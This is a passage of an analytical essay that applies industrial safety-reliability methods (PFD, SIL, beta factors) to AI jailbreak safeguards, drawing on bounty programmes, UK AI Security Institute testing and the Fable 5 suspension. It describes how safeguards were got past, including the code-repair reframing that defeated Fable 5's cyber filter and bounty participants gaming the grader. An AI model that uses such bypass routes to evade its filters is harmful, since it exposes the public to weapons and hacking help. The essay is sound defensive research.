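A computer that nobody attacks can run for ten years without a breach, so ten years without a breach may mean very little. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with the effort that attackers spend, which combines hours, money, skill and experience. Effort also covers attacks that take no time at all, such as a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then

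R(x) = P(E > x)

is the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort x. An owner who wants to know the number of breaches per year also needs to know how much effort attackers spend per year, just as a plant engineer needs the demand rate as well as the PFD.

This measure still contains a PFD, but one that depends on the attacker's budget. For a campaign of effort x, the PFD is 1 − R(x). In the simplest case, every hour of attack has the same chance of success whatever came before it. If a breach takes m hours on average, then

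PFD for a campaign of x hours = 1 − e^(−x/m)

If a successful attack takes 1,000 hours on average, a 100-hour campaign succeeds 9.5% of the time. For that rate to fall to one in 1,000, the average would have to be about 100,000 hours, or some 50 years of full-time work.

Littlewood and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that the chance per hour stays constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which makes later hours less productive, but they also learn about the system, which has the opposite effect. The two effects might roughly cancel out, but only experiments could show whether they do. Some systems might also be impossible to breach with any amount of effort, in which case R(x) never falls to zero.

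The constant-chance formula also implies that only total effort matters, so 1,000 people who each try for an hour are as dangerous as one person who tries for 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues called this approach very naive. Bounty organisers make a similar assumption whenever they report everyone's hours as a single total.

### Students attack a university network

Littlewood and colleagues suggested collecting data by having "tame" attackers attack a real system. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a first attempt at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Thirteen students spent seven weeks attacking a network of 22 workstations while other people were using it. The students had ordinary accounts on the network and an interest in computers, but they weren't professional attackers. They filed 37 attack reports and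 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days.

About two thirds of the methods used existing weaknesses or software. Nine students used the same known weakness to take control of a workstation, and all nine succeeded. Even with only thirteen attackers, the experiment showed that separate attacks can succeed for the same reason when attackers share a technique.

The students' effort was hard to measure. Some counted as one attack what others counted as two, and some didn't report all their attempts, so Olovsson and colleagues warned that the totals meant little by themselves. The automatic log recorded more than 73,000 commands, but programs issued most of them, and the students also used other computers that it didn't cover.

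Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from such experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard methods, and finally have to invent new ones. Jonsson and Olovsson expected few breaches in the first phase, when they thought success was mostly luck, and few in the last. In the middle phase, the times between breaches fitted the constant-chance formula, so they thought ordinary reliability methods might apply.

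That is encouraging, but it covers the easier part of the problem for AI safeguards. Automated experiments can already measure how well a filter resists standard methods. If the filter stops those methods, the remaining risk comes from people who invent new ones, and they succeed too rarely to provide enough data to fit a curve.

### Anthropic's bounty programmes

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test of this kind on an AI safeguard. Anthropic trained an input filter and an output filter on examples that a model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. It then opened a bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and 183 of those invited took an active part over two months.

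Participants had to find a single jailbreak that made the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answers on a list of key details. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid a total of $95,000. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% range from 3,242 to 7,417.

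None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but no report answered more than five when the answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's. Over 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so a developer could change the outcome considerably by choosing other questions.

These filters also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, a rate no company could accept in a product. Anthropic traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a fault in the conventional software around the output filter. The filter had flagged the text, but the service kept sending it for a short while afterward.

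Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading. Participants reworded questions to sound harmless, or got very long answers that scored points for their length. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the filters were stronger than the grading, and they may be right. But participants spent some of the 4,720 hours outwitting the grader instead of looking for a real jailbreak, so the total overstates how hard they tested the filters.

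Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on some of the questions would still reveal a gap. That requirement is reasonable for a weapon that takes dozens of steps, but not for a hazard where one good answer is enough.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public challenge in February 2025 in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, and if the challenge had ended then, Anthropic could have reported that no one had beaten it. In the last two days, four participants got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. The four shared $55,000.

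The conditions helped the attackers in some ways. An automatic grader showed them immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though it could update them in normal service. But a real attacker isn't limited to a week. The number of participants is also uncertain, which affects any failure rate calculated from it. Exactly 339 people passed the first question, so the count apparently leaves out anyone who didn't pass it.

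### Four systems compared

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a longer series of bounties, with maximum prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. It calls a jailbreak high-risk if it elicits answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions. In the table, a universal jailbreak reaches that level of detail on all eight.

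| Filter system | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Cheap filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Production version, which first checks the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

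An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the production version produced one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. This version flagged 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic, making it far more practical than the 2025 prototype.

The production version's lead over the other systems is less certain than it appears in the table. If it were no better than the separate filters in the first row, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of producing one or none. The prizes, some of the questions and the models behind the filters also differed between systems.

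The table lists zero for the third system, on which bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. However, according to a footnote, expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much jailbreaks reduce answer quality. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% and 49% with two kinds of disguise that evade the older filters. An attacker who uses such a disguise may therefore get a wrong answer, and a novice can't easily tell. The researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce quality less.

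### What a bounty without a winner shows

None of the 183 active participants in the 2025 programme found a universal jailbreak. If each participant counts as one campaign, the zero-failure formula gives a first estimate that the PFD is below 1.6%, at 95% confidence. But these campaigns lasted only 26 hours on average.

Estimates for longer campaigns require pooling the hours and assuming a constant chance of success per hour. On that assumption, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak support an average effort of at least 1,575 hours per jailbreak. The PFD could still be as high as 6% for a 100-hour campaign and 47% for a 1,000-hour one. Using the low end of the estimated hours would reduce the supported average to about 1,080. The result therefore supports a SIL 1 claim against someone who tries for two or three weeks, but no stricter claim.

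This all assumes that the participants resemble real attackers. Anthropic chose many of them for their experience, so they were probably better at jailbreaking than a novice who wants a weapon, but they may have been worse than a well-funded group. The payments came to about $20 per hour of effort, which is low for a skilled security researcher, so the best people may have stayed away. Someone who found a universal jailbreak could also have kept it secret or sold it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants had no reason to improve an attack once it had reached half of the full detail.

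An organiser could reduce this uncertainty by planting a weakness of known difficulty and timing how long participants take to find it. Olovsson and colleagues considered doing this in their student experiments to get more data. In a bounty, it would test the participants' ability. If none of them finds a weakness that experts find in a day, their failure to find others is very little evidence that no others exist.

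### Ten minutes and seven hours

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test models with the cooperation of their developers. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

The time needed to bypass safeguards has grown. The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Bypassing the first system's safeguards took an expert 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The AI Security Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

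The PFD against this team has been 100% every time, so it is the same for a system that lasts ten minutes as for one that lasts seven hours. The difference matters because far fewer people will persist for a day than for ten minutes, which is probably the best argument for measuring effort.

Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Each figure comes from one team's work on one system, and the team's methods improve from year to year, so the same system would probably take less time to break today. The figures also vary widely by subject. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

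Davies attributes the gains to the money and work that companies put into safeguards. More capable models were barely harder to break. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

In 2026 the institute was still finding jailbreaks within hours. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, an AI news site, and it worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. Penligent, a security company, reports from OpenAI's documentation that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks it knew about, and the institute expected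 further testing to uncover similar ones.

These newer figures are for cyberattacks and the seven hours were for biology, where companies have invested most, so the difference doesn't show that progress has stopped. It does mean that a developer can't assume that an effort figure for one hazard applies to another.

### From effort to expected harm

Seven hours of expert work is useful to a safety argument only if someone can say how much it reduces the risk. Sharma and colleagues sketched one way to estimate this by treating a weapons project as a series of independent steps. They gave the attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their best participant. If a project needed detailed answers at all 20 steps, the attacker would get them about once in 27,000 tries. But the steps are not independent when one technique works on most of them, and a universal jailbreak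 would give the attacker every answer.

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is more thorough. Each red team member tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours that person has spent evading the safeguards. A universal jailbreak would appear on the curve as a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to longer periods.

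Account bans need separate treatment, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time on jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban anyone, but tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their hours. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team can't use.

The next step is an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the AI adds:

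expected harm per year = a × D × average of p(t)

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. The average runs over how long different people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates this first with no AI and then with the guarded AI. The difference is the uplift.

Experts estimate p(t) for people with no AI and for people with an unguarded one. The curve for the guarded AI is the unguarded one with the evasion time added:

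p_guarded(w + E) = p_unguarded(w)

where w is the time the work would take with an unguarded model, and E is the additional time needed to get the same requests past the safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but say that developers can make all of them err on the safe side, though this is easier for some than for others. One cautious assumption is that safeguards reduce risk only by taking up attackers' time, which leaves out the worse answers that disguised requests often get. The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Real attackers could skip the best-guarded questions and look up those answers elsewhere, which would make the model too optimistic. It also treats attempts as independent and fixed in number, which is no longer true once people share a jailbreak.

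### The same safeguards as a PFD

An invented example shows how the output differs from a PFD. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack and each spends twelve weeks on it. One in 100,000 succeeds without AI, and one in 2,000 succeeds with an unguarded model. The red team finds that the help an unguarded model gives in three weeks takes nine weeks longer to get from the guarded one. Twelve weeks with the guarded model therefore provide as much help as three weeks with the unguarded one, and experts estimate that this much help gives a one in 20,000 chance of success.

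| | Chance of success per attempt | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| Unguarded AI | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| Guarded AI | 0.005% | 0.005 |

The guarded model adds 0.004 successes a year, or one every 250 years. If each success kills 1,000 people, the model adds four expected deaths a year, which the developer can compare with a limit.

The PFD is hard to state because it depends on what counts as a failure. It is 100% if any dangerous help counts, since every attacker got some, but zero if the help must match what an unguarded model gives, since no attacker got that much. An all-or-nothing safeguard would need a PFD of about 8%, in the SIL 1 band, to leave the same risk, because the AI would add 0.049 successes a year without safeguards and adds 0.004 with them.

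The number of attackers and the number of deaths are both guesses, but they cancel out of that ratio. The ratio still depends on the shape of p(t). If three weeks of unguarded help gave a chance of one in 5,000 instead of one in 20,000, the equivalent PFD would be 39%, which is outside the SIL scheme. A red team can measure how long evasion takes, but not how much three weeks of good advice helps someone obtain a weapon.

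The institute's figures would make these safeguards look much worse. If a novice could find a universal jailbreak in seven hours, as the experts did, and it kept working, the safeguards would add less than a day to a twelve-week attempt, and the equivalent PFD would be close to 100%. A developer relying on this kind of argument must therefore show that novices are far slower than experts, or that bans and updates soon make a jailbreak useless.

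### One month to respond

To account for shared jailbreaks, Clymer and colleagues simulate a worst case in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes a service's safeguards fail completely. The risk rises gradually, because people partway through an attempt still need weeks to finish it. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer that responds within the promised month would be in time.

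The simulation assumes the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, or when. That seems doubtful, since news of an unguarded model could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. The rule also depends on the harm being slow. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for attacks that need only a few requests, and leave those to future work.

The one-month period begins when the developer identifies the problem. To find problems sooner, the red team in the hypothetical service searches the internet for new jailbreaks and may buy them on black markets. A jailbreak that one group keeps to itself could still go unnoticed for much longer. In the simulated case, a developer who took more than two months to notice a jailbreak could follow the one-month rule and still exceed the limit.

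## Evidence from safeguards in use

Once a safeguard is in service, real attackers test it every day, and the developer doesn't have to recruit or pay them. Industry values evidence from use. An engineer choosing between a new valve with a flawless certificate and an older model that has worked for ten years in forty similar plants may well prefer the older one. IEC 61508 accepts such evidence through the "proven in use" argument, in which a manufacturer uses a component's operating record to show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the required SIL.

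The manufacturer has to know how much the component has been used in conditions like those of the new application. The record must cover one unchanged version. Somebody must also have noticed and recorded every dangerous failure, because an unrecorded failure counts as a success.

If a filter met these conditions, evidence would build up quickly. At 10,000 campaigns a year, the figure used in the earlier illustrations, the filter would face 3,000 of them in about 110 days. If none succeeded, the developer could claim a PFD below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence. Testing with volunteers would take about 115 person-years to support the same claim.

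### A filter's service record

A popular service may handle billions of conversations, but only the harmful ones are demands on the safeguard, and they aren't labeled. The developer can't count them from what the filter flags, because the misuse campaigns that matter most are the ones it missed.

A separate search would help estimate how many harmful campaigns a filter misses. Suppose a team searches stored conversations without looking at the filter's verdicts and finds 200 harmful campaigns, of which the filter had stopped 190. That suggests a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 5%. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a later catch. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, which is doubtful here because a disguise that gets past the filter will often get past the team as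 well. The true PFD is therefore probably higher than 5%.

Successful attacks also stay hidden. If the tank's shutdown valve fails on demand, there is an explosion or at least an alarming pressure record, whereas a customer who gets an answer because a filter failed has no reason to report it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company keeps customer data from that model for 30 days so that its staff can study jailbreaks. But a weapons project can take months, and if the company deletes the text after 30 days, the early conversations will be gone before anyone has a reason to look for them.

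Safeguards rarely stay the same for long. A day after Fable 5's launch, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would change how one safeguard worked, and that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. Anthropic added a new cybersecurity filter on 1 July. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a change on 7 August that made the biology safeguards switch users to a weaker model about 85% less often. Even if the biology safeguards had stayed fixed between those two dates, and all 10,000 campaigns a year were about biology, only about 1,000 campaigns would have arrived in that time. If none had succeeded, that would support a PFD of 0.3%, provided that the developer could be sure it had missed no failures.

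### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so Fable 5's public release depended on its safeguards. Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours, by Anthropic's count, without finding a universal jailbreak. CyberScoop, a security news site, gives the total as 1,000 hours. If every hour has the same chance of success, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak support an estimate that finding one takes at least 330 hours on average, and 3,000 hours support an estimate of at least about 1,000.

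Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got past the cybersecurity filter within days. *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a Luta Security post by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, describes their experiment. They gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it did repair the code, which required finding the flaws. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

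Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). According to a source at Anthropic, at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. the government sent an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from the models, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off that night.

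Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws were minor, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that the industry could hardly release new models if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall. It later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration.

The government saw the jailbreak as a bypass of the only safeguard between the public and Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises an account by David Sacks, a presidential adviser. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that the company refused, and that a way to operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they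 were less capable than Mythos.

Most outside experts who spoke up sided with Anthropic. Moussouris wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order, arguing that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so. Anthropic had shown Moussouris the Amazon paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. The letter is therefore weak evidence about what Amazon found, though it is good evidence of how much defenders value AI code repair.

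I would separate two things that both sides tended to run together.

The output was apparently harmless, which supports Anthropic's position on the damage done. But a small change of wording was enough to produce it, and officials could reasonably wonder what a determined attacker would find with more time.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter.

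### The 99% figure

Anthropic reported that the new filter blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases, which is a success rate for one known technique. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of campaigns use the technique and all of them succeed before the fix, while 2% of the other campaigns succeed. The PFD is then 6.9%. If the new filter stops 99% of the campaigns that use the technique, the PFD falls to 1.95%, and nearly all of the remaining failures come from campaigns that don't use it. If the 5% then switch to another method that works half the time, the PFD rises to 4.4%.

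Anthropic gives neither the number of cases behind its "over 99%" figure nor how much they varied. About 300 tests without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence. It is also unclear whether a case is a prompt or a campaign. Anthropic says that any information that gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Some of these cases may not be demands. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what the filter should stop. The list classes repairing simple or already known flaws as a benign use, which the filter isn't meant to block. It classes finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, and the filter blocks much of this only as a precaution. Part of the 99% may therefore be false blocks.

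Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't give a rate. Those requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so the user gets a worse answer instead of none. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. If slower repairs leave more flaws open, the filter could lead to more successful attacks even while it lowers the PFD. The published figures are not enough to compare the two effects.

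The Commerce Department had ordered the restrictions. Researchers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That description is compatible with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 10⁻² or 10⁻⁴, so it couldn't have settled the argument.

### The safety margin

Anthropic expected narrow bypasses and designed its filters to allow for them. The filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look clearly safe. Anthropic calls the blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak therefore gets answers only to requests within the margin. Anthropic classed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor.

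The gas detector in a plant has a margin too, since its alarm goes off at 20% of the concentration at which the gas can ignite. But the engineer knows the size of that margin, and the gas has to pass the alarm level before it can ignite. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that building in extra strength works where a system responds smoothly to some identifiable stress, and that software normally has neither a smooth response nor an identifiable stress. An attacker doesn't have to work through an AI safeguard's margin first, because a universal jailbreak can release the dangerous material directly.

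Breaches of the margin could still serve as warnings, as near misses do in a refinery. To estimate a failure rate from them, the developer would need to know what proportion of the techniques that breach the margin also reach dangerous material, and that proportion could change with each new technique.

A wide margin burdens users by blocking harmless requests. An author using the name seconds0 ran a small test of the launch version, in which the filters blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology. Opus 4.8 answered every question. This is weak evidence on its own, and it concerns biology rather than hacking, but Anthropic's later decision to relax the biology safeguards suggests the problem was real.

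### If there had been an agreed target

If Anthropic and the government had agreed before the launch that fewer than one campaign in 1,000 may obtain serious help with a cyberattack, they would have had to define serious help, which was the subject of most of the dispute. Anthropic's later list requires the filter to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, so the Amazon result would not be a failure. An official who objects to any public access to Mythos's hacking ability would count it as one. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company. A written definition would probably have revealed the disagreement before the launch.

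The target would also have made clear that some failures are expected. With 10,000 campaigns a year, safeguards that exactly meet it fail ten times a year on average and have about a 9% chance of failing at least once in their first three and a half days. One early failure is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that the safeguards miss the target. The Amazon result is even harder to interpret because it came from researchers looking for weaknesses rather than from a random sample of real campaigns.

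Neither side could have shown whether the safeguards met the target. Even 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak are consistent with a probability of failure on demand of about 10% against a 100-hour campaign, which is a hundred times the target.

An agreed repair time might have helped more than the number. A plant can sometimes keep running with a broken shutdown valve, because its safety documents can set a maximum repair time and require other protection in the meantime. Anthropic got 90 minutes, while the safety case by Clymer and colleagues allows a month. Both sides could have agreed in advance on a repair time between those two, with Anthropic sending all security-related requests to a weaker model until the repair was done.

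### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to make such disputes easier to settle. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | The score is higher if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | the jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | the same technique works on more targets and tasks |
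| Ease of weaponisation | turning the technique into an attack takes less skill and effort |
| Discoverability | the technique is public or easy to find |

The sum of the scores gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

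The Amazon bypass would apparently be CJS-0 on Anthropic's account, because other models could do the same things. The government would disagree about the capability gain, so the scale wouldn't have settled the argument, but it would have narrowed it to a question both sides could test.

Both CJS levels and SILs go up to 4, but they measure different things. Engineers assign a SIL before anything has failed to limit how often a safety function may fail, while assessors use a CJS level to rate the severity of a failure somebody has already found. A model with one known CJS-3 jailbreak may be more or less reliable than a model with twenty CJS-1 jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, whose scores help security teams decide which software flaws to fix first but also don't measure a program's reliability.

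A behaviour's CJS level can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw first would have scored high, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding what to fix first. But as public models improve, more jailbreaks will drop to CJS-0, even if attackers are doing more damage.

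Anthropic called the scale an early draft, and it does not appear to have published a final version as of early December 2026.

### Diminishing returns from repairs

Anthropic also opened a programme for outsiders to report Fable 5 jailbreaks, which it can then fix. Each fix should make the safeguards more reliable. Software engineers have long estimated such improvements with reliability growth models, which predict the time to the next failure from the times between earlier ones.

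Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system, whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time rose almost 12-fold, but the mean time to failure rose less than four-fold. If the same trend continued, making the system ten times as reliable would take about 80 times as much testing. That extrapolation is based on a single program, though Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing diminishing returns in their work.

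After developers fix the common faults, rare ones remain. In Edward Adams's IBM data, for example, a third of the faults each appeared only once in about 5,000 years of running time.

An AI service that holds a million conversations at once accumulates 5,000 years of running time in less than two days, so even very rare faults will occur regularly. Users of ordinary software would eventually report a crash, but a user who gets a harmful answer by accident may not recognise it as a failure.

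Repairs may improve filters more than they improve ordinary software, because retraining on one jailbreak may also stop similar ones, whereas correcting a line of code usually removes a single fault. But retraining may also weaken the filter elsewhere, and most reliability growth models assume that repairs do no harm.

Developers could find out which effect is larger by publishing the hours that testers spend between accepted jailbreaks. The hours matter because a month with few jailbreaks in a bounty program may only mean that the testers were busy with another company's model. Littlewood and Strigini recommend trying several reliability growth models on such data and trusting those whose earlier predictions were accurate.

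### Carrying evidence over to a new version

A developer that updates its filter doesn't have to lose the whole service record. The new version can fail on a demand only if the old one failed on it too, or if the old one stopped it and the new one lets it through. So, for the same mix of demands,

new PFD ≤ old PFD + d

where d is the share of demands that the old version stopped but the new one doesn't. The developer can estimate d from requests that the old filter blocked, which are far easier to find than the ones it missed. If 3,000 randomly chosen harmful requests from that group are all still blocked, d is below 10⁻³ with 95% confidence.

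Most of the work is finding the requests that are truly harmful. If 99% of blocked requests are innocent, reviewers need to read about 300,000 to find 3,000 harmful ones. They can't count every newly allowed request as a failure, because an update like the one to Fable 5's biology safeguards is supposed to allow most of them.

### Monitoring and planted requests

Proof tests limit how long a hidden hardware failure can last. A developer could test its AI safeguards in a similar way by sending harmful requests through its own service, from ordinary-looking accounts and at random times. Airports test baggage screeners like this, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images. The developer knows how many requests it planted and that all of them are harmful, so it doesn't need to label them afterwards.

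Planted requests would reveal a crashed filter, a new product that nobody connected to the filter, or a retrained version that no longer recognises an old attack. Testing every hour instead of every week would shorten the time such faults go undetected. But planted requests cover only the attacks that the developer already knows, whereas a good proof test exercises nearly everything a valve has to do.

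A developer needs monitoring and outside reports to learn about new jailbreaks. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report includes offline monitoring, threat intelligence and rapid response, and evaluates the effectiveness of rapid response separately. After the suspension of Fable 5, the company also announced a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

The speed of response can be part of a failure estimate. A weakness doesn't develop with time, but attackers discover it at a particular moment, much as a valve jams at a particular moment. If they discover λ universal jailbreaks a year, each stays usable for D years on average, and a share s of campaigns uses it while it works, then, as long as the periods don't overlap,

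added PFD ≈ λ × D × s

With four jailbreaks discovered a year and 30% of campaigns using each one, taking two weeks to close each jailbreak adds 0.046 to the PFD, and taking one day adds 0.0033. To keep the addition below 10⁻³, the developer would have to close each jailbreak within about seven hours of its discovery.

The new filter for Fable 5 went into service about three weeks after Amazon found the bypass. Those three weeks probably overstate how long the retraining took, because they included long talks with the government while the model was offline. They also leave out any time attackers might have been using the technique before Amazon found it. A developer could estimate how long such use would go undetected by having staff use a working jailbreak from an ordinary account and timing how long the monitoring team takes to notice.

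## Whether layers of safeguards multiply

Developers usually deal with the weakness of one safeguard by adding others. A request to a leading chatbot may have to get past an input filter, the model's own refusals and an output filter, and the company may ban accounts that keep trying. If the two filters each miss one attack in a hundred, together they miss one in 10,000 only if their misses are independent. Multiplying the figures would raise the claim by two SILs without improving either filter.

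The multiplication is correct only if the filters fail independently, meaning that an attack that beats the first filter has the same 1% chance of beating the second as any other attack. At 95% confidence, 300 clean tests of each filter support a PFD of 10⁻² for each, and multiplying gives 10⁻⁴. Testing the pair directly for 10⁻⁴ takes 30,000 clean tests, so assuming independence replaces 29,400 tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify this assumption at the reliability that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for it are too weak.

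### The beta factor

Hardware engineers correct for shared failures with a beta factor, β, which is the share of one channel's failures that strike the other channel at the same time. If each channel has a PFD of p, then

PFD of the pair ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 10⁻² and β at 10%, the shared part is 10⁻³ and the independent part is about 8×10⁻⁵. The pair fails on about 1.1×10⁻³ of demands, eleven times the 10⁻⁴ that simple multiplication gives, and nearly all of these failures come from the shared part. A third channel exposed to the same shared causes would make the independent part negligible but leave the shared part at 10⁻³.

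Two complete sets of equipment for the tank had a calculated PFD of 2.6×10⁻⁵, which is in the SIL 4 band. With β at 10%, the PFD is about 4.6×10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band and only just meets the tank's target of 5×10⁻⁴.

Lowering β therefore helps more than adding copies. Separate rooms and power supplies protect against fires and power cuts, but not against a design fault that every channel contains. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky note in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that, for this reason, nuclear plants commonly use channels of different designs, each with its own inputs and processing.

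### Demands that are hard for everyone

In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed the same remedy for software and called it N-version programming. Several teams write a program from one specification without talking to each other, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Supporters hoped that the programs would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this doesn't follow. For each demand x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Later work, such as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, calls this the difficulty of the demand. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

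chance that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the simple product. The second is zero if every demand is equally difficult and positive otherwise. The programs below each have a PFD of 1%, but the PFDs of the pairs differ by a factor of 100.

| How difficulty is spread | Variance of θ | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
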